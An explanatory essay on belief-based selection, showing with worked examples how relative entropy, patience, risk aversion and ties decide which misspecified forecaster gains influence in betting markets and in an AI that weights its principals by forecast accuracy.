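# Belief-based selection when no forecaster holds the true model

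## How to measure which wrong forecaster is closest to the truth

Belief-based selection is any process that moves wealth or influence toward whoever forecasts best. Betting markets do this because traders who bet more on what happened end up with more money. Some proposed rules for artificial intelligence do it too. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) considered an AI that makes decisions on behalf of several principals, who may be people or organizations. They concluded that the AI should shift the weight it gives to each principal's wishes over time, according to how well that principal's beliefs fit what the AI observes.

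Suppose two principals share an AI, and influence over it follows forecasting success. If one of them holds the true probabilities, the long-run winner is easy to guess. It is harder to guess when both have wrong beliefs about the world. In the standard models, the principal whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up in charge, but "closest" has a technical meaning that differs a good deal from the everyday one.

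A forecaster is anyone or anything that assigns probabilities to future observations, such as a trader, a principal or a statistical model. A forecaster is misspecified if the true probabilities are not among the possibilities it considers; *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines misspecification as giving probability zero to the true parameter. Misspecification is probably normal. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, describe statistical models as inevitable approximations of reality, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* starts from the concern that there may be no realistic motivation for the usual assumption that the truth lies inside the model.

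A forecaster can be misspecified without ruling out any event. For example, someone who is certain that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time is misspecified, but still thinks both heads and tails are possible.

### How influence drifts

Suppose Ada and Ben own a plant and have left its running to one AI. Every day a certain pump either fails or keeps working, and the true chance of failure is 1%. Ada believes it is 3%. Ben believes it is 0.1%. Neither of them ever changes their mind. At the end of each day the AI multiplies each owner's share of influence by the probability that the owner gave to what happened, then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. (The same arithmetic governs wealth in a simple betting market, and the probabilities that a Bayesian gives to rival theories.)

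Rescaling affects both owners alike, so only the ratio of their shares matters. Each pump failure, which is rare, multiplies the ratio of Ada's share to Ben's by 0.03/0.001, or 30. If they started with equal shares, Ada now holds about 97% of the influence. When the pump works, as it usually does, the ratio is multiplied by 0.97/0.999, or about 0.971, which would lower Ada's share from 50% to 49.3%.

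Long chains of multiplication are awkward, so it helps to take logarithms. The log odds between two forecasters are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their shares. The unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. In these terms a pump failure adds 3.40 nats to Ada's log odds over Ben, and a quiet day takes away 0.0295. Write a(x) and b(x) for the probabilities that Ada and Ben give to an outcome x. Each observation then changes the log odds by

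ln( a(x) / b(x) ).

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, work out where this leads for investors who stick to fixed bets, and their argument carries over directly. Add up the changes over T days and divide by T. The starting ratio drops out as T grows, so an owner who began with a small share suffers no permanent handicap. What remains is an average over days. If the days are independent and the true probabilities p(x) stay put, the law of large numbers turns that average into an expectation:

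Σ p(x) · ln( a(x) / b(x) ).

The last step is to compare both owners with the truth instead of with each other. The relative entropy of a forecast q from the truth p, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D(p||q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) ).

The relative entropy D(p||q) is the average log-probability that a forecaster loses per observation by using q when the truth is p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast is exactly right. Since ln(a/b) equals ln(p/b) minus ln(p/a), the expectation above is D(p||b) − D(p||a). Ada's log odds over Ben therefore change with each observation, on average, by Ben's relative entropy minus her own. The owner with the smaller relative entropy is the closer forecaster, and that owner's share tends to one.

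The AI only multiplies by numbers that Ada and Ben have supplied. It doesn't have to calculate a relative entropy, which would require the true probabilities, and nobody in the example knows those. The pump's own unpredictability lowers every forecaster's score by the same amount per day on average, so it cancels when the AI compares two of them.

### A bigger error in points can be a smaller error

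For the pump, the two-outcome version of the formula gives a relative entropy of 0.0092 nats for Ada and 0.0141 for Ben. Ada is closer by this measure, so she will end up in charge, even though her forecast is off by two percentage points and Ben's by less than one.

| Forecast (truth is 1%) | Error in percentage points | Squared error | Relative entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.000100 | infinite |
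| 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9% | 0.9 | 0.000081 | 0.0026 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 0.000400 | 0.0092 |

In a typical hundred days, Ada gains 3.40 nats on Ben from the one failure and loses about 2.92 over the ninety-nine quiet days, so she finishes roughly half a nat ahead. Ben does worse because his forecast is off by a factor of ten, while Ada's is off by a factor of three. But if the true chance of failure were 0.8% instead of 1%, Ben would be closer to the truth.

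Overestimates and underestimates of the same size are also far from equivalent. A forecast of 1.9% misses by exactly as many points as Ben's 0.1%, and its relative entropy is less than a fifth of his. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved the general version. Of two forecasts that miss by the same amount in opposite directions, the one with less confidence in the likelier outcome gets the better logarithmic score on average. (The logarithmic score is the log of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so a smaller relative entropy and a higher expected log score are the same thing.)

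The order of D's arguments also matters. D is 0.0141 nats per observation when the truth is 1% and the forecaster believes 0.1%, but only 0.0067 when the two probabilities are swapped.

Squared error, the basis of the Brier score that meteorologists have long used, ranks Ada and Ben the other way round. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks rankings like this are a reason to drop the score. In one of Jewson's examples, an event has a true chance of 10%, and the Brier score favours a forecast of 0 over a forecast of 25%. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that for any event with a true chance below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true chance. Even an owner who called pump failures impossible would therefore get a better expected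 Brier score than Ada.

Jewson's case against the Brier score openly appeals to intuition, and people with different purposes could reasonably grade forecasts differently. In belief-based selection, the updating rule fixes the measure. Shares are multiplied by probabilities, so the logarithms of those probabilities add up, and relative entropy determines the long-run outcome whether or not anyone finds it a sensible grade.

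### The long run can be very long

Drift is an average, and for rare events the fluctuations around it are large. Ada gains 0.0048 nats a day in expectation, which over 1,000 days amounts to a factor of more than 100 in her favour. But she is ahead after 1,000 days only if the pump has failed at least nine times, and ten failures are expected. Ben therefore has about a one in three chance of leading at that point. After 10,000 days, or 27 years, his chance is still around 7%.

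Earthquake forecasters face the same difficulty. Serafini and colleagues take as their standard case a true probability of 0.001, which is comparable to the estimated chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the one that struck the city. They compared a forecast of 0.001 with one a third as large, over 10,000 map cells. Using confidence intervals, they found that the log score favours the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells have an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than two do. If the higher forecast is correct, the expected number is ten, so the comparison will most likely be inconclusive even with 10,000 observations and a threefold difference between the forecasts.

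The drift result offers limited reassurance because it establishes only which forecaster wins eventually. Over a period that a principal would care about, the forecaster with the larger relative entropy can easily hold most of the influence.

### A forecaster who says "never"

Now suppose Ben rounds his 0.1% down to zero. His relative entropy becomes infinite, because the formula divides the true 1% by zero. He still does well at first, because on every quiet day he gets the best possible score for having given probability one to what occurred. Each quiet day he gains about 0.01 nats even on a forecaster who knows the true probability. The chance that the first 100 days are all quiet is 37%, and if they are, Ben's standing relative to that forecaster improves by a factor of 2.7.

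When the pump then fails, the AI multiplies Ben's share by zero, and no later success can restore it. Easley and colleagues write that, in a market, an investor who keeps putting nothing on a state that can occur will lose everything.

A forecaster who calls an event impossible gains, on average, about one nat on a perfect forecaster before the event happens, whether the event's true chance per period is one in a hundred or one in a million. The total is nearly the same because a rarer event makes the gain per period smaller but the wait longer, so the forecaster also stays ahead for far longer.

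Theorists usually rule such people out at the start. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, assume that every trader gives positive probability to every state that can occur, reasoning that a trader who did otherwise would not survive, so leaving them out loses nothing. That reason is good enough for a theorem about the limit, but it is weaker when the question is who steers an AI during the years before the first failure, because the denier does better than everyone else in those years.

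Organisers of forecasting contests face this problem because they have to publish finite scores. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* reports that *FluSight*, a contest for forecasting influenza in the United States, cuts the log score off at −10. With natural logarithms, that is the score for a probability of about one in 22,000. The cut-off means the score is no longer proper, so forecasters can sometimes expect a better score by reporting probabilities they don't believe. Someone who believes an outcome has a one-in-a-million chance does better to report zero and move that probability to another outcome, because the score is −10 either way if the unlikely outcome happens.

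### The formula has no place for stakes

Relative entropy depends only on the true probabilities and the forecaster's probabilities. Ben's original forecast of 0.1% has a relative entropy of 0.0141 whether a pump failure leaves a puddle on the floor or poisons the town. Similarly, Blume and Easley find that, under a mild condition, survival in their market depends only on the traders' beliefs and patience, not on their payoff functions.

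The log score is the standard recommendation for high-stakes work, though it doesn't account for how much harm an event does. It compares two probabilities by their ratio, and in expectation it weights that ratio only by how often the event occurs. Serafini and colleagues suggest it for alarm systems, where overconfidence can be deadly, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to anyone who cares about telling very low probabilities from extremely low ones. Both recommendations are right when the alternative is the Brier score.

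According to Jewson, someone who knows in advance which decision a forecast will serve can judge the forecast by the quality of the decisions that follow, but otherwise has to judge it on its own merits, using a general score. An AI that allocates influence by log score is doing the latter, even if it knows which decisions it is about to make.

When the owners forecast several independent events, the relative entropies for each event add. Suppose Ada now gives the pump the correct 1% chance of failure, while Ben goes back to 0.1%. A delivery also arrives each day, with equal chances of coming before or after noon. Ben knows this, but Ada thinks the chance of a morning delivery is 60%. Her error about deliveries gives her a relative entropy of 0.0204 nats a day, while Ben's tenfold underestimate of pump failures gives him 0.0141. Ben is therefore the closest forecaster overall, and in the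 long run he takes over the decisions about the pump as well.

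## A betting market in which every trader is wrong

The designers of Ada and Ben's AI chose the rule that multiplies their shares of influence by probabilities. In a betting market, ordinary buying and selling produce the same arithmetic without anyone choosing it. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) shows this with an example small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose that each day has a 60% chance of rain, independent of the other days. Cora is certain that the chance is 50%, Dan is certain that it is 75%, and neither ever revises their belief. They can buy rain tickets, which pay one unit of money the next day if it rains, and dry tickets, which pay one unit if it doesn't. Economists call such tickets Arrow securities. A market with a ticket for every possible state is complete, meaning that traders can bet on anything that might happen.

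Both traders have logarithmic utility, so doubling their consumption adds the same utility however rich they already are. They also share a discount factor, a number below one that multiplies the value of consumption for each period of delay. A more patient trader has a discount factor closer to one.

### Where the price comes from

A trader with log utility and discount factor β consumes the fraction 1 − β of their wealth each day and stakes the rest, splitting the stake between the tickets in proportion to their own probabilities. Cora always puts half of her stake on rain, and Dan always puts three quarters of his. Ticket prices don't affect the split, so if rain tickets double in price, a log trader buys half as many and spends the same amount.

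Suppose Cora and Dan each stake 100. Cora spends 50 on rain tickets and Dan spends 75, for a total of 125. Each winning ticket pays 1 and the whole 200 is paid out, so there must be 200 tickets of each kind. A rain ticket then costs 125/200, or 0.625, and a dry ticket costs 0.375.

That 0.625 is the average of the two traders' beliefs. With any number of traders, write r(i) for trader i's share of all wealth and ρ(i) for the probability that trader i gives to rain. The price of a rain ticket is then

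q = Σ r(i) · ρ(i),

the average belief weighted by wealth.

Now suppose it rains. At 0.625 apiece, Cora's 50 bought her 80 rain tickets and Dan's 75 bought him 120, so Cora's share of the wealth falls from 50% to 40%. On a dry day it would have risen to 67%. In general, when it rains, trader i's new share is

r(i) · ρ(i) / q,

and on a dry day 1 − ρ(i) and 1 − q take the places of ρ(i) and q.

This is Bayes' rule, with wealth shares in place of probabilities. Suppose a statistician considers only two theories, that the chance of rain is 50% and that it is 75%, and starts by giving each a probability of one half. After a rainy day, the statistician applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each theory's probability by the chance of rain under that theory, then dividing by the overall chance of rain, 0.625. The probability of the 50% theory falls to 40%, as Cora's share of the wealth did. The next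 day's ticket price will be 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65, which is also the statistician's new forecast. A trader's starting share of the wealth corresponds to the statistician's prior, the probability given to a theory before seeing any evidence.

The match is exact only for log utility, but it holds approximately for a wide class of utility functions. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, compared today's price of a payment that depends on a whole history of states with the discounted probability of that history for a Bayesian who mixes all the traders' beliefs. Massari proved that when all traders have the same discount factor, the ratio of the two stays between fixed bounds forever, for every sequence of events. It follows that a trader is driven out if and only if this Bayesian forecasts better than that trader in the long run.

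### Two hundred rounds

Each rainy day multiplies the ratio of Cora's wealth to Dan's by 0.50/0.75, or two thirds, and each dry day doubles it. Dan therefore gains relative to Cora on most days, but he gains less on a rainy day than he loses on a dry one. Cora's relative entropy from the truth is 0.020 nats and Dan's is 0.054, so the natural log of the wealth ratio rises by an average of 0.034 a day.

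| Rounds | Odds from average drift, Cora to Dan | Price at those odds | Chance that Dan is richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.625 | they are equal |
| 12 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.600 | 44% |
| 50 | 5.5 to 1 | 0.539 | 34% |
| 200 | about 900 to 1 | 0.500 | 17% |

The odds of 900 to 1 describe a typical run, but runs vary widely. After 200 rounds the average log odds are 6.8 nats, with a standard deviation of 7.6. Dan is still ahead at that point if it has rained on at least 127 days, compared with the expected 120. After 1,000 rounds his chance of being ahead is about 2%.

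The price column is odder. The market opens with an error of 2.5 percentage points, passes through the right answer, and settles on an error of 10 points. Selection has made the price worse. At the start the price mixed one belief that was too low with another that was too high, and the errors largely cancelled. Blume and Easley call this balancing, and point out that it can make a market more accurate than any of its traders. But balancing needs traders on both sides who still have money. Once Cora owns nearly everything, the price is simply her opinion. (The early accuracy was a coincidence in any case, since it depended on Cora and Dan starting out equally rich.)

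Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote the economist Armen Alchian on competition between firms: "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." In the rain market, Cora and Dan both have the wrong model. Over a long enough run it will rain on about 60% of days, an outcome they both regard as practically impossible. Cora wins because the probability she gives to the actual history shrinks more slowly than Dan's.

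### The survival index

The general result drops log utility and allows traders to differ in patience. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

s(i) = ln β(i) − D(p||ρ(i)),

which is the log of the trader's discount factor minus the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs from the truth. Their theorem is that any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes with probability one, in the sense that the trader's consumption tends to zero. If one trader alone has the highest index, and the total amount available to consume is constant, prices converge to that trader's beliefs, right or wrong. (Ties for the highest index need a separate argument.)

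The utility function is missing from this formula, which may seem strange, since attitudes to risk affect how people bet. The proof shows why it disappears. In a complete market, traders go on making deals until no further deal would suit both sides, so the outcome is Pareto optimal. This means that at every point in every possible history the product

λ(i) · β(i)^t · P(i) · u′(i)

must be the same for all traders. Here λ(i) is a fixed weight that reflects the trader's starting wealth, t is the number of periods so far, P(i) is the probability that the trader gave to the history up to now, and u′(i) is the trader's marginal utility, the value to them of a little more consumption.

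We set this product for Dan equal to the same product for Cora and take logarithms. The log of the ratio of his marginal utility to hers is then a constant, plus t times (Cora's index − Dan's index), plus random fluctuations that become negligible when divided by t. Since Cora's index is higher, the ratio grows without limit. Her marginal utility can't tend to zero, because she can't consume more than the whole economy contains. Dan's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which under the usual assumptions happens only as his consumption tends to zero. The proof requires only that the utility function behave normally near zero.

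Utility still affects the speed of selection. Suppose marginal utility is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption and γ is relative risk aversion. Log utility is the case γ = 1. The ratio of the two traders' consumption is then the ratio under log utility raised to the power 1/γ. If Cora and Dan both had a γ of 4, the typical ratio after 200 rounds would be 5.5 to 1 instead of 900 to 1, because cautious people make smaller bets and so lose money more slowly. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), which studied investors with mistaken beliefs about economic growth, found in its calibrations that selection is "excessively slow".

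Patience and accuracy trade off one for one in the index. Patient traders save more, and over time a higher savings rate can outweigh worse bets. If Cora has a discount factor of 0.95 and Dan has one of 0.99, her index becomes −0.071 and his becomes −0.064, so Dan takes over and the price settles at 0.75. He would also drive out someone who knew the chance of rain was exactly 60%, if that person's discount factor were below about 0.938.

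Errors about rare events are especially easy to outweigh in this way because the loss in nats is so small. If Ada and Ben were traders betting on pump failures, Ben's tenfold underestimate would leave him only 0.0048 nats a day behind her. If his discount factor were half a percent higher than hers, the result would reverse.

Blume and Easley also extend the index to economies that move between conditions, such as normal times and crises, with different probabilities in each. They calculate the trader's relative entropy in each condition, then average the results, weighting each condition by how often it occurs. If an economy is in crisis 1% of the time, a trader whose forecasts are perfect in normal times but have a relative entropy of 1 nat in a crisis has an average penalty of only 0.01 nats per period. That is half of Cora's penalty for believing 50% instead of 60%.

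### When some bets are not for sale

The theorem assumes a complete market. Blume and Easley showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) that its conclusion can fail in incomplete markets, where the accurate trader may have no way to bet against the inaccurate one.

Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset, which two people buy from a third. The asset doubles its buyers' money every period. One buyer knows this, and the other is certain that the asset will triple their money. Both have the same discount factor and a relative risk aversion of one half, and people with those preferences save more when they expect a higher return. The accurate buyer saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. Both earn the same return on their savings, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate buyer's grows by a factor of 1.5 each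 period. If they begin with equal wealth, the accurate buyer has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods.

The optimist wins because the mistaken forecast leads to extra saving, not because of accuracy or luck. Given a ticket that paid out only if the asset tripled, the accurate buyer could sell it to the optimist and keep the price each time. Blume and Easley report a more elaborate version of the example in which adding the missing securities reverses the outcome and the optimist vanishes.

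The example also depends on the traders' utility function, which matters in incomplete markets too. Traders with log utility save the same fraction of their wealth whatever return they expect, and Blume and Easley credit Alvaro Sandroni with observing that log traders with correct beliefs are favoured even in incomplete markets. Blume and Easley don't offer a general rule for who survives in such markets. In one studied by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay, where the only assets are money and one risky security, a trader can be accurate and patient and still be driven out.

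### When the economy keeps growing

The proof used the fact that Cora's consumption has a ceiling. In an economy that grows forever there is no ceiling, her marginal utility can tend to zero, and the argument breaks down. Blume and Easley work out what replaces it for traders with constant relative risk aversion. If total consumption grows at a rate g, the index effectively becomes

ln β − D − γg.

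Suppose Cora and Dan are again equally patient, in an economy that grows by 2% a round. If her γ is 3 and his is 1, growth adds 0.06 to her penalty and 0.02 to his. With their relative entropies included, the totals are 0.080 for Cora and 0.074 for Dan, so Dan wins despite having the worse beliefs. Someone with a high γ gets little from extra consumption once they are rich, so if they expect to be richer later, they prefer to consume now and save less. Blume and Easley note that the same thing would happen in an economy with no uncertainty, so it is misleading to think of γ here as an attitude to risk.

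When everyone has the same γ, the new term cancels and the more accurate trader wins again. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* reaches the same conclusion for investors with identical preferences, and adds that even slight differences in preferences can let someone with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs dominate.

Even when traders have identical preferences, the accurate one does not always prevail. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) models two traders who each start with half of a stock. The stock pays out once, at the end, and neither trader consumes anything before then. One trader knows the average growth rate of the eventual payout, and the other has it wrong. If both have log utility, the accurate trader prevails. If both have a γ above 1, a moderate optimist prevails instead, while pessimists and extreme optimists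 still lose. The moderate range is wide. With a γ of 3 and a volatility of 18% (a value the paper uses in its illustrations), it includes any overestimate of growth up to about 13 percentage points per period.

In this model, the optimist's buying makes wealth in bad outcomes cheap relative to wealth in good ones. The accurate trader therefore buys wealth in bad outcomes and gives up wealth in good ones, including very likely ones. This is sensible for a cautious person, but it usually leaves the accurate trader poorer than the optimist. The accurate trader can't make up the difference by saving more, because nobody consumes until the end.

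Kogan and colleagues also found that a trader can lose nearly all their wealth and still affect prices. In one example, both traders have log utility and one is strongly pessimistic. A quarter of the way through the economy's life, the accurate trader almost certainly owns nearly everything. Yet over a wide range of outcomes, the stock is about five times as volatile as it would be without the pessimist. The pessimist's influence lasts for roughly the first third of the economy's life.

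The pessimist does this by spending the little money they have left on claims that pay only in an economic disaster. There is very little to consume in a disaster, so even a small sum spent on these claims changes their price a great deal, which in turn affects the stock's price. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2016), in *Market selection*, later derived separate general conditions for survival and for influence on prices.

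### When there are infinitely many traders

In 1991, J. Bradford De Long and three colleagues argued roughly that a crowd of bad forecasters can survive as a whole even if nearly everyone in it fails, because some will be lucky. Blume and Easley reply with a model in which every trader bets on a separate coin and a correct bet doubles the money staked on it.

Suppose each coin has a 60% chance of heads, but some log traders believe the chance is 75%. They put three quarters of their stake on heads and the rest on tails, which multiplies the stake by 1.5 when the coin lands heads and by 0.5 when it lands tails. Their average gain is 10% a round, compared with 4% for traders who know the true chance. But because gains and losses compound, the average gain is a poor predictor of long-run growth. Over a long run, the overconfident traders' stakes shrink by about 3% a round, while the accurate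 traders' stakes grow by 2%.

With infinitely many traders on each side, the overconfident group takes over, because at any given time a tiny minority with increasingly extreme luck holds enough wealth to keep the group's average growing at 10%. With any finite number, nobody stays that lucky forever, so every overconfident trader eventually falls behind. The outcome therefore depends on whether the number of traders or time goes to infinity first. Blume and Easley insist on taking the time limit first, since real economies have finitely many traders.

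*Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) shows that a continuum of traders can change the result even in a complete market with bounded consumption. In the example, an urn starts with one red and one white ball. In each period someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Informed traders can see the contents of the urn, so their probabilities are always correct. The other traders are dogmatists, each certain that the chance of red is some fixed number, and between them they cover every number from zero to one. Every dogmatist is wrong, because the contents of the urn keep changing.

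If γ is below 1, the informed traders gradually lose everything. As a group, the dogmatists forecast just as well as the informed traders, because drawing from this urn is mathematically equivalent to picking a chance of red at random at the outset and keeping it forever. But the dogmatists save more. Each one thinks the market has mispriced the tickets and expects a high return from betting against it, and people with a γ below 1 save more when they expect a high return. When γ is one half, the ratio of the informed group's consumption to the dogmatists' falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. If γ is above 1, the dogmatists save less and the informed traders win.

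Prices nevertheless end up correct. As the urn fills, each extra ball matters less, and the proportion of red settles. The wealth ends up with the dogmatists whose fixed number happens to match that proportion. This is the reverse of the rain market, where the most accurate trader won and the price was wrong. Massari's result requires a continuum of dogmatists, because with any finite number, the chance that one of them matches the final proportion exactly is zero, and the informed traders win in the end.

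## Traders whose beliefs are equally far from the truth

In the complete markets that Blume and Easley study, every trader whose survival index is below the highest vanishes. This result does not determine what happens when several traders share the highest index.

Suppose Eve and Finn bet on a fair coin. Eve is certain that the chance of heads is 60%, and Finn is certain that it is 40%. They have log utility, the same discount factor and the same starting wealth. The relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to each trader's beliefs is 0.0204 nats, so neither has an advantage.

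Every head multiplies the ratio of Eve's wealth to Finn's by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every tail divides it by 1.5. The log of this ratio therefore goes up or down by 0.405 with equal chances, so it is a random walk with no drift. The ratio depends only on how far heads are ahead of tails. When heads are 12 ahead, Eve is 130 times as rich as Finn and holds more than 99% of the wealth, and when tails are 12 ahead the positions are reversed. Such a walk reaches every level and keeps returning to it, so neither trader vanishes.

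One of them passes 99% after 144 flips on average. The other then needs a net swing of 24 flips to do the same. The median time for that swing is about 1,300 flips, but it has a one in ten chance of taking more than 36,000, and the average is infinite.

Neither Eve nor Finn is ever permanently wiped out, but one of them usually holds nearly all the wealth. After 10,000 flips there is a 91% chance that one of them holds more than 99% of it, and after a million flips the chance is 99%. Such swings in wealth also occur in incomplete markets. Blume and Easley report that Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay found them in the market with only money and one risky security, where, if two or more traders survive, each is reduced to almost nothing infinitely often.

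Eve's and Finn's errors are opposite and equal in size, but they rarely cancel out in the price. The price of a heads ticket is the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, 0.4 and 0.6, so it is exactly right only when the two are equally rich. That requires equal numbers of heads and tails, and the chance of this after 10,000 flips is below 1%. The price is nearly always close to 0.4 or close to 0.6. In the abstract of the 2009 journal version of *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley favour selection over balancing as an explanation of how information gets into prices.

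### Corners, edges and the middle

A coin has only two outcomes, so one number, the surplus of heads, describes how lucky each side has been. With S possible states, we need S − 1 numbers. Let z(s) be the number of times state s has occurred minus the number expected. These surpluses sum to zero across states, so the last one follows from the others, and together they form a random walk in S − 1 dimensions.

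In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley describe each trader's beliefs by a vector with S − 1 entries as well. The entry lo(i,s) is the log of the probability that trader i gives to state s, divided by the probability that trader i gives to the last state. (These are odds between states, unlike the log odds between traders used so far.) For two log traders tied for the highest index, the wealth ratio then obeys

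ln( w(i)/w(j) ) = constant + Σ z(s) · ( lo(i,s) − lo(j,s) ).

The richest trader is therefore, roughly, the one whose vector reaches furthest in the direction that luck has taken.

If the vectors of all the tied traders are plotted as points, their convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. A trader is extremal if their point is a corner of the hull, interior if it is inside, and boundary if it is on an edge or a face but is not a corner. Each corner reaches further than any other point in some range of directions. Whenever luck goes far enough in one of those directions, the extremal trader at that corner owns nearly everything, and this happens infinitely often. An interior trader has no such direction and can hold a noticeable share only while the surpluses are all small at once.

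The 2006 draft of *The Market Organism* contains two theorems about which tied traders survive. With two or three states, all of them survive, although the fraction of time that boundary and interior traders hold a given share of consumption shrinks to zero. With four or more states, extremal and boundary traders survive and interior traders vanish.

An example shows why the fourth state matters. Suppose four states are equally likely, and each of four traders gives a different state a probability of 40% and the other three 20% each. Each trader's relative entropy is 0.050 nats. A fifth trader, Gail, knows the true probabilities but is less patient. If the others have a discount factor of 0.98 and hers is about 0.932, all five are tied, and Gail's probability vector is the average of the other four.

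With log utility, each rival's wealth relative to Gail's doubles for every time their favourite state occurs beyond the expected number. If everyone began equally rich, Gail has less than 1% of the total wealth once any one state has occurred seven times more than expected. She recovers only if all four counts are close to their expected numbers again at the same time.

| Equally likely states | Dimensions of the walk | Chance of exact balance at round t falls like | Expected exact balances in a million rounds |
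|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/√t | 800 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/t | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/t^1.5 | 0.29 |

Over an endless run, the expected number of balances grows without limit with two or three states, though extremely slowly with three. With four states, it never exceeds 0.29. Near-balances follow the same pattern. The walk is recurrent in one or two dimensions, meaning that it keeps returning to the neighbourhood of its starting point, and transient in three or more, meaning that it eventually leaves for good. With four states, Gail therefore vanishes, although she is the only trader who is right and nobody has a higher index. Prices eventually stop coming close to the truth, because that would require a fairly even division of wealth among the other four traders, which never happens again after some point.

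The example depends on Gail's impatience. In their 2008 chapter, Blume and Easley note that when all traders have the same discount factor, every tied trader is extremal, so all of them survive with any number of states. This is because averaging the vectors of several equally inaccurate traders always gives beliefs closer to the truth than theirs. An interior trader must therefore be more accurate than the traders around them, and can be tied with them only by being less patient. In his lecture slides *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets* (2011), Blume sums up the case of four or more states: "Survival requires much patience and extreme beliefs."

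The number of states is only a rough guide to whether a trader in the middle survives, which depends on how many dimensions the tied traders' vectors span. If all the vectors lie in one plane, the walk that decides between the traders is two-dimensional, and a trader in the middle survives however many states there are. Blume avoids this case by requiring that some rival beats the interior trader whichever direction the walk takes. The draft's claim about boundary traders also needs correcting when there are five or more states. A boundary trader can then be in the middle of a three-dimensional face, and such a trader vanishes for the same reason as Gail.

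### Time in the lead never settles

The draft, marked "very incomplete" on its title page, also claims that the fraction of time in which an extremal trader consumes more than any given share of the total converges to a positive number. Eve and Finn are a counterexample to this claim.

The fraction of flips at which Eve is ahead follows the arcsine law, a standard result about symmetric random walks. Its distribution is U-shaped, with the most lopsided splits the most likely, and has the same shape for a thousand flips or a million. There is a 41% chance that one of the two traders leads for more than 90% of the time. If the game never ends, the fraction does not converge, and it repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to both zero and one.

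The mistake seems to come from a step in the proof that treats the regions favouring extremal traders as "positive recurrent", meaning that the process returns to them often enough to have a stable long-run frequency. A random walk without drift has no such frequencies. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this step, so extremal traders still come to hold nearly everything infinitely often, and the time in which a boundary or interior trader holds a substantial share still becomes negligible.

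Two later accounts, the 2008 chapter by Blume and Easley and Blume's slides, repeat the results about what happens infinitely often but give no limits for shares of time. In the 2009 abstract, Blume and Easley again state that having the highest index is not sufficient for survival. Massari describes the condition in the 2009 article as an elegant geometric construction that applies only when the states are independent draws from fixed probabilities and every trader believes they are.

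Blume and Easley suspected that prices might not be right even on average over time, and hoped to prove it, but the draft leaves the question open. The arcsine law implies that prices are not right on average in Eve and Finn's market, because the average price over a long run depends on which trader happened to lead for longer. There is only about a 6% chance that this average is within one percentage point of the true 50%, and a 29% chance that it is within one point of 40% or 60%.

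### Three traders on a curve

Blume and Easley illustrate how ties affect prices with a market that has three states and log traders with equal discount factors. They draw a closed curve around the true probabilities, through all beliefs with a relative entropy of 0.18 nats. For instance, if the three states are equally likely, a trader who assigns 63% to one state and splits the rest evenly has beliefs on this curve. Three traders, P, Q and R, have beliefs at different points on the curve, and everyone else in the market has beliefs outside it and vanishes.

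P, Q and R all survive. The price is a weighted average of their beliefs, so it moves within the triangle whose corners are those beliefs, and it comes arbitrarily close to each corner infinitely often. If the truth is inside the triangle, Blume and Easley think it at least possible that prices are about right on average, though the shares of time spent near each corner do not settle here either. If Q and R move along the curve towards P, each trader remains as accurate as before, but the triangle can stop containing the truth, in which case no weighted average of the three beliefs is correct.

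If Q's beliefs move even slightly inside the curve, they are closer to the truth than those of P and R, so P and R vanish and the price converges to Q's beliefs. If Q's beliefs move outside the curve, Q vanishes and the price moves back and forth along the line between P and R for ever. A tiny change in one trader's beliefs therefore determines whether one, two or three opinions survive in the market.

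### Losing to whoever is lucky

Gail vanishes even though none of the other four traders has beliefs closer to the truth than hers. She would survive against any one of them alone, because their wealth ratio would be a one-dimensional random walk. Against all four, she vanishes because some rival is always far ahead of her, though not always the same one.

Massari gives a simpler example of this. Two traders bet on a fair coin, one believing that the chance of heads is 1/3 and the other that it is 2/3. A third trader copies the beliefs of the richer of the two, and uses 1/2 when they are equally rich. The copier is ruined, even though copying the most successful investor seems prudent and involves no fees here.

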